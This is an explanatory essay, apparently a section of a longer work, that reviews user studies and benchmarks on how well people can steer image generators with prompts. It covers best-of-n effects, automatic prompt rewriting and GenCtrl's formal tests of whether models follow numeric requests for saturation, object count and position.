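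Vafa and colleagues conclude that iteration doesn't lead to "reliable improvements", and for an individual user that is right, since in over a third of cases four revisions left the image further from the goal than the first try. But revision does help on average. The image improved in 62% of the 554 comparisons, well above the 50% expected by chance, where the standard error would be about 2 percentage points. Average DreamSim similarity also rose. In the comparison that left out the two DALL-E models, it went from 0.639 on the first try to 0.683 on the third and 0.695 on the fifth, with standard errors under 0.01, so the gain was small and mostly complete by the third try.

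This also removes most of the apparent conflict with a similar user study by Trinh et al. (2025). *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Prompts?* reported that revising prompts significantly improved the match with a target image, as judged both by people and by automatic measures. The average match can improve significantly even if many participants make no progress.

The result varied by model. The fifth image was closer 74% of the time with Photon-flash, but only 51% with Stable Diffusion 3 Large and 54% with Flux 1.1 Pro Ultra, neither clearly different from chance.

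### Whether the words or the model failed

A poor reproduction may mean the participant described the target badly, or that the model did not follow a good description. The researchers tried to distinguish these two causes with a measure they call prompt-output misalignment. Raters saw a participant's prompt with the target and the image the prompt had produced, and decided which of the two the prompt described better. The misalignment score is the share of cases in which they chose the target.

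Suppose the target shows a red bicycle with a wicker basket, and the participant asks for exactly that. If the model leaves out the basket, the prompt describes the target better than it describes the generated image, and the omission is hardly the participant's fault.

The average score was 0.54 for first prompts and 0.62 for fifth. Vafa and colleagues take the first number to mean that "more than half the time" a person's description fits the target better than the generated image. That is correct, but 0.54 is very close to 0.5, the score raters would produce by guessing.

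A model that followed prompts perfectly should score 0.5 or lower. Its image would contain everything in the prompt, so if the prompt also described the target accurately, both images would fit and raters would split evenly. If the prompt got something wrong, such as calling a maroon bicycle orange, the model's image of an orange bicycle would fit the prompt better than the target would. Scores above 0.5 are therefore evidence that the model didn't fully follow the prompt.

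The paper gives standard errors of 0.07 for the first average, 0.54, and 0.06 for the second, 0.62, but those are about the size one would expect for a single model with fifty-odd comparisons. If the ten models' scores are independent, the standard error of their average should be closer to 0.02. The first average would then be less than two standard errors above 0.5, which is weak evidence that it is higher, and the second would be about six above, which is strong evidence. With the first prompts, only DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, both at 0.64, stood out individually.

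The argument therefore depends on the fifth prompts, and the rise from 0.54 to 0.62 needs explaining. The optimistic explanation is that participants learned to describe the target better, but the models' images did not improve to match. Another possibility is that the prompts grew longer, and each added detail was one more thing the model could get wrong.

A selection effect can also raise the misalignment score, even if participants describe nothing better and the model follows prompts no less closely. A participant who sees that the basket is missing will naturally write about it in the next prompt, so the revised prompts concentrate on what the model has already done badly. Allen seems to have worked this way too, repeating the elements that Midjourney had left out.

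*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* suggests one reason why accurate words can fail. Its experiments introduced three defects into the training data of diffusion models: some concepts were rare, some captions left out things that were in the picture, and some concepts always appeared together. As the data got worse, prompts quickly lost their ability to produce a concept, but experimenters could often still produce it by adjusting the model's internal activity directly. At least in this artificial setting, defects in the training data caused a steerability gap, where the model could still draw something that prompts could no longer get it to draw.

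### How much blind rewriting achieves

Participants' best images were better than their last ones and, measured by DreamSim, scored on average 23% higher than their first. Some improvement would be likely even without learning, because anyone who makes five different pictures and keeps the best will probably have something better than the first. The gain therefore doesn't by itself show that participants looked at the results, worked out what the model had got wrong, and fixed it.

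Vafa and colleagues tested this with a control that could not learn. They gave 100 participants' first prompts to GPT-4o, a language model, and told it to write four "different, more detailed variations" of each. GPT-4o did not see the target or any of the generated images. The researchers then generated images from the four variations, found the one most similar to the target, and recorded how much closer it was than the participant's first image. If none of the four was closer, they recorded a gain of zero.

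The blind procedure achieved 52% of the human gain with four rewrites, the same number the participants had, and 87% with 20.

A little probability theory explains how a procedure that knows nothing about the goal can do so well. Suppose that the similarity scores of different attempts are independent draws from a normal distribution. The chance that one draw falls less than $x$ standard deviations above the mean is $\Phi(x)$, so the chance that all of $n$ draws do is $\Phi(x)^n$. For five draws this reaches one half at $x \approx 1.13$, which makes that the median position of the best draw. The average position of the best draw is slightly higher:

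| Number of draws | Average height of the best draw above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 standard deviations |
| 20 | 1.87 standard deviations |

The gain comes entirely from making several draws and keeping the best, since the individual draws are no better than before. It also grows slowly, and four times as many draws raise it by only about 60%. Even if Allen's 2,500 images had been independent draws of this kind, the best one would have been only about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean.

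The calculation fits the experiment closely. Because the researchers counted losses as zero, the participant's first image was effectively one of the draws, so four rewrites make five draws and 20 rewrites make 21. The expected gains are 1.16 and 1.89 standard deviations, a ratio of 0.62. The reported percentages, 52 and 87, have a ratio of 0.60. Two results are too few to confirm the model, but the improvement from four rewrites to 20 is about what luck would produce.

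By the same arithmetic, people did better than "52%" suggests. If 1.16 standard deviations is 52% of the human gain, the full gain is about 2.2 standard deviations, and it takes between 40 and 50 random draws for the best one to score that high. On these assumptions, four revisions by a person who could see the target did as well as about 40 or more by a machine that could not, so looking at the pictures evidently helped quite a lot.

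The share of the human gain due to luck is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Only the rewriting was blind. The first prompt came from someone who had seen the target, and the best image was chosen by comparing it with the target. The instruction to be "more detailed" may also have helped, because detailed captions had produced the targets. In that case, some of GPT-4o's 52% came from better prompts, and luck accounts for less. But participants may have made bolder changes to their prompts than GPT-4o did. Bolder changes spread the scores more widely, which puts the best of five further above the mean, so luck could account for more than 52% of the human gain. Running each first prompt four more times, unchanged, and keeping the best result would have been a cleaner control.

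Rewriting a prompt without knowing the user's goal is a good idea when the user sees several versions and can discard the bad ones, but a poor idea when the software substitutes one version for what the user wrote. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds* describes an experiment with 1,891 participants in which a language model automatically rewrote the prompts of some DALL-E 3 users. Rewriting cut DALL-E 3's advantage over the older DALL-E 2 by nearly 58%. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a single random draw in the table above has an expected gain of zero, and a rewriter that doesn't know the goal can easily do worse than that by adding brick and ivy to a wall that should be white.

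### Choosing among pictures

If people recognise what they want more easily than they describe it, they might do better by pointing at pictures. Vafa and colleagues built a simple system that let people do this and tested it with 500 new participants.

The participant writes one prompt and gets one image. From then on the prompt stays fixed. In each of four rounds, the system offers two variations of the current image, and the participant either moves to one of them or stays put. To make a variation, the system mixes fresh noise $\epsilon$ into the noise $z$ from which the current image grew:

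$z' = \dfrac{(1-s)\,z + s\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{s^2 + (1-s)^2}}$

The number $s$ sets the size of the step. At $s = 0.1$ the new image starts from nearly the same noise as the old one, and at $s = 1$ it starts from entirely new noise. The denominator keeps the strength of the noise constant, since the model is designed for noise of a particular strength.

If the step size $s$ is too small, the two suggestions are too similar for the participant to choose between, and if it is too large, they lose whatever was already right. The team used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to pick the step size for each round. In 60,000 simulated sessions, a program stood in for the user and always chose the image closest to a target, and the system learned which step sizes led to the best final images.

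The researchers tried this on ordinary scenes from PixelProse captions and on abstract tile patterns, which are hard to put into words. The table shows the average gain in DreamSim similarity to the target from the first image to the last, and how often the last image was closer.

| Method | Scenes: average gain | Scenes: last image closer | Tiles: average gain | Tiles: last image closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
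| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing images, step size not learned | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing images, step size learned | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

For scenes, choosing among images led to improvement in 74% of cases, compared with 55% for text, and the average gain was about twice as large. That ratio is rough because the gain from text was uncertain (0.025, with a standard error of 0.010). The difference between 74% and 55% is reasonably reliable, at about three standard errors.

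But the comparison favours image choice for reasons unrelated to whether pictures work better than words. Participants choosing images could always keep the current one, whereas for those rewriting prompts, the experiment compared the fifth image with the first, even if the third was the best. Suppose all the images had been independent random draws and the participants perfect judges. The last of five images would beat the first 50% of the time, while the best of five would beat it 80% of the time, because the first has only a one-in-five chance of being the best. Image choosers saw up to nine images, counting the first, so they could have reached 89% by luck alone. Much of their advantage may come from being able to keep a good image and from seeing more images.

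The advantage is still real for users despite that, and Keirsey's inpainting gave him a similar one. But it does suggest that a text interface could improve a good deal by letting people return to their best result so far and continue from there, which would be easier than training a system to suggest images.

Choosing among variations is also limited by the prompt. Without changing it, the café owner can move towards a version with a pale wall and a low sun, if one turns up. But if the prompt never mentioned a bicycle and the model has drawn a scooter, no plausible number of rounds will produce the bicycle.

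All of these sessions used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that was already old by the time of the experiment. The researchers needed a model that ran quickly for hundreds of people and gave them access to its noise, which commercial services don't offer. Text steering might have done better with a model that follows prompts more closely, leaving less room for image choice to improve on it.

In the version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, Vafa and colleagues give reinforcement learning less prominence. In the March abstract they had attributed the improvement of more than 2x to "reinforcement learning techniques", but in the published abstract they attribute it to "simple image-based steering mechanisms". Bentley (2025), in *The Steerability of Generative Models*, a master's thesis from May of that year, had given reinforcement learning more prominence by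 naming the technique "Reinforcement Learning for Human Steering". The published paper's emphasis seems better, because in the March results, choosing images with no learned step size already gave 1.6 times the gain of text for scenes and 1.8 times for tiles, and the further benefit of learning was within the margin of error on some measures. The finding that steerability is poor appears in all three abstracts.

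### From copying to creating

Unlike most people who use image generators, the participants knew exactly what they wanted, because they could study the target image. They didn't have to decide whether the bicycle had a basket, for example. The experiment therefore removes what Subramonyam and colleagues call the intentionality gap, but leaves the difficulty of finding words that work. One might conclude that real users do even worse.

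However, the participants also had less freedom than real users. A café owner making a menu may be happy with any of thousands of pictures, as long as it has a whitewashed wall and room for the café's name. A participant had to match one picture, including the bicycle's bell and the crack in the plaster, and raters could mark the result down for any visible difference, even one the owner wouldn't care about. The owner can also change their mind when a result suggests something better, but a participant had to match the target even if another picture was more attractive.

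These two differences have opposite effects, and the study doesn't show which is larger. The 60% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of ordinary users who are disappointed. It better supports the narrower claim that people with a specific image in mind often can't get it from a model that is able to make it.

Other researchers also treat copying and creating as separate tasks, and someone could easily be good at one and bad at the other. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* cites the steerability study as an example of work with a clearly defined goal, and contrasts it with open-ended tasks such as making a beautiful picture, where exploring and selecting matter more than precision. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), which compares professional artists with laypeople, gives participants one task of each kind. They first write a prompt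 to produce an image similar to a reference, then one to produce an image as different from it as possible, and each time they choose the most suitable of four results.

Each target image was the model's response to an ordinary caption, so it was fairly typical of that model's output. Creators often want something less typical. Qwen-Image could produce the woman mover in the study by Dai and colleagues, but its defaults were strongly biased against her. A benchmark built from typical outputs will contain few such cases, and may therefore understate how hard it is to produce unusual images.

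The difficulty also arises with text. Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the study with five language models, in which 62 people tried to get a model to rewrite a news headline into a given target headline. Raters judged the last version closer to the target than the first only 47% of the time, which is no better than chance. This was partly because participants could not use any word of the target that was missing from the original headline. The café owner can use any word that describes the intended image, including "whitewashed".

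The ten image models date from 2022 to 2024, and participants in the main study could steer them only with text. They could not use inpainting or reference images, or ask for a change to the picture they already had. The same method would also work for generators with such tools. Researchers would give people a target the model had made, let them use every tool the model offers, and measure how close they get.

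## How many attempts people need to match a target image

Vafa and colleagues stopped their participants after five tries, and more tries might have brought them closer. In an earlier experiment with no such limit, *ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2023), players of an online game saw a target image and wrote prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1 until they were satisfied or gave up. After each prompt, the game showed the new image and scored its similarity to the target from 0 to 100. Between March and May 2023, 2,250 players submitted 51,026 prompts for 191 targets. Players averaged about nine prompts per target, compared with Allen's 624 for one picture.

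The score came from CLIP, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. Each target had a fixed seed, but players could not normally expect an exact copy, because some targets were photographs from Wikipedia and others were AI images made with a different seed. To allow for this, the researchers scaled the scores so that the original prompt or caption, run with the player's own seed, would score 100. A low score therefore reflects the player's wording much more than an unlucky seed. The scores still match people's judgments only roughly. When 140 paid participants rated their own images, the correlation between ratings and scores was a little under 0.6.

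Changing the prompt raised the score 48.6% of the time, and for most targets the rate was between 40% and 60%. Another 10.2% of changes moved the score by less than a point, and the remaining 41% or so lowered it. Even so, the average score rose from 56.7 on the first prompt to 73.0 on the final one.

That rise is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. Vodrahalli and Zou use "last" and "best" almost interchangeably for the final prompt, so the 73.0 probably includes the benefit of picking the best of several images. The best of nine independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If a player's scores on one target had a standard deviation of 11 points, which is plausible on a 100-point scale, luck alone would produce the 16-point rise.

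Different players reached high scores with quite different descriptions, so there was no single right wording to learn. Players mostly made small edits to their own first prompt, and their best prompts were, on the whole, no closer than their first ones to the prompt that had generated the target image.

### The expected number of attempts

Vodrahalli and Zou used the game to estimate how many prompts it takes to get an adequate image, which they defined as one scoring at least 81. For each target, the calculation goes as follows:

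1. Sort the scores into five bands: 0–20, 21–40, 41–60, 61–80 and 81–100.
2. Count how often a score in one band was followed by a score in each of the others, using every player's attempts. First prompts count as moves from a separate starting state.
3. Turn the counts into probabilities.
4. Simulate many players who move between bands with those probabilities, and average the number of prompts they need to reach the top band.

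This is a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of the next step depend only on the current state. The researchers call the result "steerability", although a higher number means the model is harder to steer. It is a number of attempts, whereas Vafa and colleagues measure a shortfall in quality.

A smaller example can be solved by hand. Suppose the target is the café owner's bicycle picture and there are only three bands, with these invented probabilities:

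| Current state | Next image poor | Next image fair | Next image good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Poor | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fair | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Let $P$ be the expected number of further prompts for someone with a poor image, and $F$ the number for someone with a fair one. Each of them has to write at least one more prompt, and then continues from wherever it leads:

$P = 1 + 0.6P + 0.3F$

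$F = 1 + 0.2P + 0.6F$

The solution is $P = 7$ and $F = 6$. A new player writes one prompt, which gives a poor image half the time and a fair one 40% of the time, so the expected total is

$1 + 0.5 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 6 = 6.9$

Some players would need many more prompts than the average. About half of these players would have a good image by their fifth prompt, but one in five would still not have one after ten. The average also depends heavily on the chance of going from fair to good. If that chance were 0.1 instead of 0.2, and more players stayed at fair, the expected total would rise from 6.9 prompts to 10.

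Because the chain has no memory, it cannot show learning. A player whose fifteenth image is fair has the same prospects in the calculation as one whose second image is fair, however much the first of them has found out about the model. The calculation also assumes that players who quit would have gone on with the same chances as everyone else. And the researchers added one to every count, to avoid probabilities of zero, which pulls the results for rarely played targets towards five prompts. (With five equally likely bands, that is how long it takes on average to hit the top one.)

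### Which images took more attempts

People needed the fewest attempts to match real photographs and pictures of cities, nature, landmarks and famous people, and the most to match AI-generated images, fantasy scenes and human art. The charts in the conference version of Vodrahalli and Zou (2024) show averages below 14 prompts for every category, but some individual targets needed about 50.

They suggest that the model was trained mostly on real-world images, and that prompts for AI art often name artists and styles that ordinary players don't know. They also warn that some categories may have contained easier pictures, and the ranking looks fragile. Nature targets were among the easiest by expected attempts but had the lowest average score of any category, 53.8, against 65.7 for cities. Both results can be right because expected attempts are averaged over targets and scores over prompts,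 so a few difficult nature pictures that drew many prompts could lower the average score.

When the target showed a famous person or landmark, players who used the name, or another key word, in at least one prompt needed significantly fewer attempts. The name is probably the most useful word they could have typed. Targets also took longer when the original prompt gave very different images with different seeds, which suggests that the prompt left much of the picture unspecified.

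The researchers also had GPT-4 play the game, with up to 20 attempts per target. When it saw its previous images and scores, its average score improved for about 15 rounds, and it did better than when it saw only the target. GPT-4 needed no more attempts than people did in any category. An early version of Google's Gemini did not improve with feedback, but it had not been trained for conversations of more than one turn.

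### Twenty people with ten tries each

Trinh et al. ran a smaller experiment in late 2024, with 20 participants from one American university. Each participant made ten attempts at each of ten target images, for 2,000 prompts in all. Each target showed an astronaut, a cat, a man, a robot or a woman. Stable Diffusion 3.0 generated both the targets and the participants' images with the same seed, so anyone who entered the original prompt would have reproduced the target exactly.

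Afterwards the participants ranked their ten images for each target from most to least similar. Trinh et al. compared these rankings with four automatic measures, using a coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.5 counts as poor:

| Measure | What it compares | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual Similarity | Features from several layers of an image-recognition network | 0.686 |
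| CLIP B32 | CLIP's numerical summaries | 0.620 |
| CLIP L14 | The same, from a larger version of CLIP | 0.527 |
| ImageHash | Short binary codes made from the images | 0.250 |

The first three agreed moderately with people's judgments, and Trinh et al. dropped ImageHash from the rest of the analysis. Participants saw the score for only half of their targets, and seeing it did not reliably change how much they improved.

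Similarity rose with practice. Trinh et al. estimate that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the first try scored on average 0.053 lower than the tenth, and the sixth scored 0.023 lower. Similarity therefore rose by 0.030 over the first five revisions and by 0.023 over the last four, which is almost the same rate. Trinh et al. conclude that progress levels off around the seventh try, because from then on the difference from the tenth is no longer statistically significant. If there is a plateau, however, their estimates place its start at about the eighth or ninth try.

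People's own rankings also suggest that they learned. In the 150 rankings that Trinh et al. counted, the tenth try came top 44 times, the ninth 21 times and the first only 12 times. Without learning, each try would have come top about 15 times, so picking the best of ten random results can't explain the pattern. Something besides learning probably contributed, though, because the tenth image won twice as often as the ninth, although the two were practically identical in measured similarity to the target. Participants knew which try was their last, and may have saved their best prompt for it or favoured the result. Trinh et al. acknowledge that the fixed number of tries may have biased the later ones.

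### An older and a newer model on the same targets

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, by Eaman Jahani and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence that people learn to steer image generators. First released in 2024 and published in a journal in April 2026, it describes the experiment behind The Decoder's report on automatic rewriting. In December 2023, 1,893 people each tried to reproduce one of 15 stock images, including photographs and graphic designs, using at least ten prompts. The researchers randomly assigned them DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting, without telling them which. Participants were paid $4, and the best fifth earned an $8 bonus.

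To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers generated ten images from every prompt and averaged their CLIP similarity to the target. They also included all of each participant's first ten prompts, not just the best one.

DALL-E 3 users did better by 0.0164 on this measure, or 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the gap in length grew as they went on. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the text in both groups, so the extra words were not padding. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have started with similar prompts, so the growing gap must come from what they saw the model do.

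Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on the other group's model to measure how much the changed prompts helped. The table gives the change in similarity compared with DALL-E 2 prompts run on DALL-E 2.

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Giving the old prompts to the new model accounts for 0.0084 of the improvement, or 51%. Switching to the new prompts adds the rest, which the researchers estimate separately at 0.0079, or 48%.

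The near-even split depends on the order of the two changes. If the prompts change first, while the model is still DALL-E 2, they add only 0.0020, which is indistinguishable from zero. The change of model then accounts for the other 0.0144, or 88%. Much of the gain requires both changes, because longer descriptions help only when the model can make use of them. The researchers changed the model first, which is the right order for someone who has just received a new model and wonders whether the old prompts will do. Even in that order, the 48% attributed to the prompts is imprecise. Judging by the reported significance level, their share of the total gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 90%.

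The automatic rewriting that removed 58% of the newer model's advantage often added details or changed the meaning of the prompt. Participants did not know about the rewriting, so they could not tell which parts of a picture came from their own words. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that rewriting "just doesn't work well for a task like this". The 58% may understate the harm, because GPT-4 also altered 59% of the prompts in the group meant to have no rewriting, although less heavily, according to the appendix of the 2025 preprint. The researchers could not switch rewriting off in OpenAI's system, so they had added a hidden instruction to leave that group's prompts alone.

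### When there is no target

In mid-2025 Jahani and colleagues repeated the experiment with a looser task, in which 1,857 people designed logos from short briefs, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. Participants with DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts about 25% longer, but the model accounted for 93% of the improvement. The changed prompts accounted for only 7%, which was not statistically significant. Automatically rewriting prompts did no detectable harm.

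The experiment didn't measure whether people got the logo they had in mind, so it doesn't show that steering hardly matters in creative work. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared the logos in pairs and chose the one that better satisfied the brief. A participant who wanted a single dark pine behind a barrel and worked out how to produce it would receive no credit for that if the model rated a busier design equally well. The researchers also had people judge about 19,000 pairs, but these judges often disagreed, for some briefs almost completely. The café owner's problem lies between the two tasks, because the owner would accept many pictures but has requirements that no brief mentions.

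### Why learning is easy to miss

These results seem to conflict with those of Vafa and colleagues, who found no reliable improvement over five tries. The small size of the learning effect partly explains the difference. Columbia Business School's *Better AI Doesn't Always Mean Better Outcomes* says that ordinary users "improved rapidly through trial and error", but this is a generous description, because the changed prompts improved scores by only about 0.09 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an image from a prompt adapted to DALL-E 3 would beat one from an unadapted prompt only about 53% of the time. An experiment with hundreds of people per group can detect that difference, but no individual user would notice it.

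The other part is noise. The 62% of fifth images that beat the first in that study need not mean that revision helped only a minority. Each image had its own random seed, and the figure is also what we would see if every participant's prompt improved by 0.43 standard deviations of the variation between seeds:

$\Phi(0.43/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.62$

Averaging ten images per prompt, as Jahani and colleagues did, reduces that variation by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, and the same improvement would show up in 83% of comparisons. So a person can get a worse picture from a better prompt, and may then abandon that prompt.

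In ArtWhisperer, 41% of prompt changes lowered the score even with the seed fixed, so seeds can't be the whole explanation. A small change in wording can also alter parts of the image that were already right. People do seem to learn what a model responds to, but slowly and from feedback that is often misleading.

None of these experiments used a model from 2026. Even the 2025 logo study compared DALL-E 2 with DALL-E 3. In all of them, each prompt produced a new picture instead of changing the last one, so their counts of attempts are a poor guide to systems that can change one part of a picture and keep the rest. The result on prompt rewriting may apply better, since many current systems still rewrite prompts.

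## A formal test of whether a generator obeys a graded request

In the experiments described so far, a poor picture could come from the model or from the participant's wording. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) replaces the participant with a program. The program puts a number into a fixed sentence, sends the sentence to the model and measures one property of the picture, such as how vivid its colours are or how many objects it contains. Because each request contains a number, the program can check whether asking for more of something produces more of it.

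### Prompting as a control problem

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, by adjusting its inputs and measuring the results. Cheng and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, apply it to language models and image generators. A session starts from a context $x_0$, which may be empty. The user sends an input $u$, here a prompt, and the model responds with a text or an image $x$. A "readout" $h$ turns that response into a measurement, $y = h(x)$. For the café owner's menu, $h$ might count the bicycles in the picture.

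The *reachable set* is every value of $y$ that the permitted inputs $U$ can produce from a given start after $t$ turns:

$R(x_0, U, t) = \{\, y : \text{some inputs } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \text{ in } U \text{ give } y_t = y \,\}$

It is much narrower than the producible set, because it contains values of one property, not whole images, and allows only certain prompts.

The *controllable set* contains the values reachable from every starting context. A single unusual context could leave this set empty, so the researchers include any value reachable from at least 90% of contexts. *Coverage* is the share of the desired range that lies in the controllable set. If the owner might want anywhere from one to ten bicycles, and the model can produce only one to six, coverage is 60%.

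*Calibration* is how closely the result follows the request, and the researchers measure it in three ways. Spearman's correlation is 1 if a larger request always gives a larger result, Pearson's correlation is 1 if the results lie on a rising straight line, and the mean absolute error is the average distance between request and result.

Only calibration depends on which request produced which result. If the owner asks for two bicycles and gets seven, the model still counts as having reached seven on any measure that ignores the request.

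### What the samples can establish

Nobody can try every prompt, so GenCtrl estimates these sets from samples. The researchers divide the range of $y$ into $N$ bands, send randomly chosen requests, and record where the results fall. Suppose a band comes up with probability at least $p$ on each request. The chance that $m$ requests all miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$, and the chance of missing at least one of $N$ such bands is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, they need

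$m \ge \dfrac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$

and at least $N$ requests in any case. With ten bands of saturation and the paper's settings of $p = \delta = 0.05$, this comes to 104 images. The calculation assumes nothing about how the model works, so it applies equally to a commercial generator whose design is secret. When the researchers checked it 200 times on a language model, the guarantee held, and about 40 samples would have been enough.

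To estimate a controllable set, they repeat the procedure from many starting contexts and keep only the values reached from every one. One of their text experiments used 61 contexts with 204 sessions each.

With 95% confidence, the samples have found every band that comes up at least 5% of the time. A band that never appears is therefore probably rare, but not necessarily impossible. A band with a 1% chance of appearing in each request has about a 35% chance of not appearing in 104 requests. The result holds only for the prompts, starting contexts and measurement in the test, so a result for "40% saturation" does not carry over to "muted colours".

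The estimate uses a lenient standard for what a model can reach. The paper counts a value as reachable if a single image comes within 10 percentage points of it, so five images with saturations of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% would cover the whole range.

But the estimate is strict about starting contexts, because one failure in any context removes a value. Suppose 95% of contexts can produce a value and the rest never do. The value meets the 90% definition, but it would pass a check of 61 contexts only about 4% of the time ($0.95^{61}$). According to a footnote in the paper, the estimate includes every value that meets the definition, but this is true only of values reachable from every context.

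This strictness can make a fairly reliable model seem unable to do the task. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly* says that the language model SmolLM3-3B "fails completely" at giving an even or odd number on request. According to Cheng and colleagues, the model usually gave the right kind of number, but not from every starting context. This problem rarely arises in the image tests, which use a single prompt each. In the count test, at least, nothing comes before that prompt, so the reachable and controllable sets are the same.

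### The saturation test

Saturation is the intensity of colour, from 0% (grey) to 100% (as vivid as possible). Cheng and colleagues asked four models for an image with a stated percentage of saturation, drawn evenly from 0 to 100, and named no subject. The models were FLUX-s and FLUX-d (apparently the "schnell" and "dev" versions of FLUX.1), SDXL (a version of Stable Diffusion), and DMD2, which generates images in very few steps.

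FLUX-s and SDXL reached the whole range, but the correlation between requested and delivered saturation was below 0.1 on both measures, so a straight-line fit based on the request would explain less than 1% of the variation in the results. With about 100 images, chance alone often produces a correlation of that size.

An invented example shows how a model can reach every value without following the requests. Four models receive the same five requests, and the middle columns give the saturation each delivers. Coverage uses the paper's tolerance of 10 points.

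| Model | Asked for 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Coverage | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 100% | 1 | 0 points |
| Scrambled | 30 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 70 | 100% | 0 | 32 points |
| Compressed | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 40% | 1 | 18 points |
| Constant | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20% | undefined | 24 points |

The scrambled model produces the same five values as the exact one, but for the wrong requests. FLUX-s and SDXL resemble the scrambled model. The compressed model can't make a grey picture or a very vivid one, but requesting more vividness always increases it, so a user can steer the model within its limits. The constant model produces the same value whatever the request, yet its average error is smaller than the scrambled model's, so average error alone is a poor measure of obedience.

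The paper describes its saturation result inconsistently, calling saturation "not controllable" in the main text but FLUX-s and SDXL "theoretically controllable" in a caption. By the paper's own definitions, the caption is right. Full coverage means that each value results from some request, so a user of the scrambled model who wanted 90% could learn to ask for 30%. But this would probably stop working if the user added a bicycle to the prompt or changed the seed. The main text seems to use "controllable" in the everyday sense of doing what one asks, which matters more to a user.

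Other research suggests that the model can handle colour but fails to connect the number to the picture. Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, found that the compressed image grid inside FLUX.1 [dev] has a structure corresponding to hue, saturation and lightness. They could set colours by changing that grid directly, without further training. *NumColor* (2026) tested prompts that gave an exact colour as a numeric code. FLUX produced a colour in the right one of 13 broad categories 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.7% for guessing. The researchers attribute this to the text encoder, which splits the code into fragments, and accuracy rose substantially when they made the model process each colour as a unit. A request for a percentage of saturation may fail for a similar reason, but GenCtrl examines only inputs and outputs, so it can't identify the cause.

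### Counting and placing objects

In the count test, each prompt asked for 0 to 20 objects of one of 80 everyday types on a white background, and an automatic detector counted the objects in each image. FLUX-s did best, with median correlations above 0.9 and a median error of 3.52 objects. A model that always drew ten would be off by 5.2. This is nearly the reverse of FLUX-s's saturation result, since asking for more objects generally produced more, though seldom the exact number.

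A correlation of 0.9 doesn't show that FLUX-s responds to numbers above ten. For requests from 0 to 20, a model that counted perfectly up to ten and drew ten objects for every larger request would have a Pearson correlation of 0.89, a Spearman correlation of 0.93, and an average error of only 2.6 objects.

Yue and Vance (2026) tested this more directly on five openly available models in *Same Layout, Different Count*. They kept the object and the starting noise fixed, changed only the number in the prompt, and had people count the objects in 3,088 images without knowing the number requested. For requests from two to eight, the larger number produced more objects in 80% to 99% of the image pairs whose counts differed. For requests from 12 to 25, the figure was 47% for FLUX.1-dev and 57% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, close to the 50% expected by chance. It was 73% for the newer FLUX.2 [klein]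 and 78% for Qwen-Image, also a newer model.

Above about ten objects, changing the requested number changed the count in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images about as much as changing the seed did, and in no consistent direction. So a model can follow a number at the low end of a scale and behave like the scrambled model at the high end. Yue and Vance also found that detectors undercount objects in crowded images. One detector counted fewer objects in FLUX.2 [klein]'s images for a request of 25 than for a request of 12, while people counted more. Some of the 3.52-object error in GenCtrl may therefore come from its detector.

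In the position test, the prompt asked for one object in the centre or in one of the four corners. The models tended to put it in the centre regardless of the prompt, and used the top corners least. FLUX-s reached all five positions and was the most accurate, but Cheng and colleagues rate control of position as worse than control of number.

They conclude that controllability is "fragile" and depends on the model, the task and the starting prompt, so people should test for it before relying on it. They add that real requests are harder than these simple ones. Even within one model, FLUX-s, results varied by task: it followed requests for a number of objects fairly well, but did not follow requests for a percentage of saturation at all.

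### Whether these failures matter to a designer

Designers usually ask for muted colours or a match with an existing picture, and rarely for 37% saturation. Such percentages are probably rare in training captions too, so the models would have had little chance to learn them. The test is good evidence that these models don't understand saturation percentages, but no evidence that they ignore the word "muted".

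Ordinary colour words seem to work unevenly. *GenColorBench* (2025) reports that accuracy was 8% to 20% lower for intermediate colours than for basic ones, and that models handled "light" better than words ending in "-ish". *HyperTransport* (2026) goes further, citing GenCtrl to claim that "more" and "less" have unpredictable effects in prompts, but GenCtrl's image tests used neither word. The nearest evidence comes from its text experiments, where the program told language models that their answer was too formal or too informal. The models often overcorrected, and sometimes barely changed their answers. When asked for a text that was 96.31% formal, Qwen3-4B scored 99.72% at first and 99.64% after four corrections.

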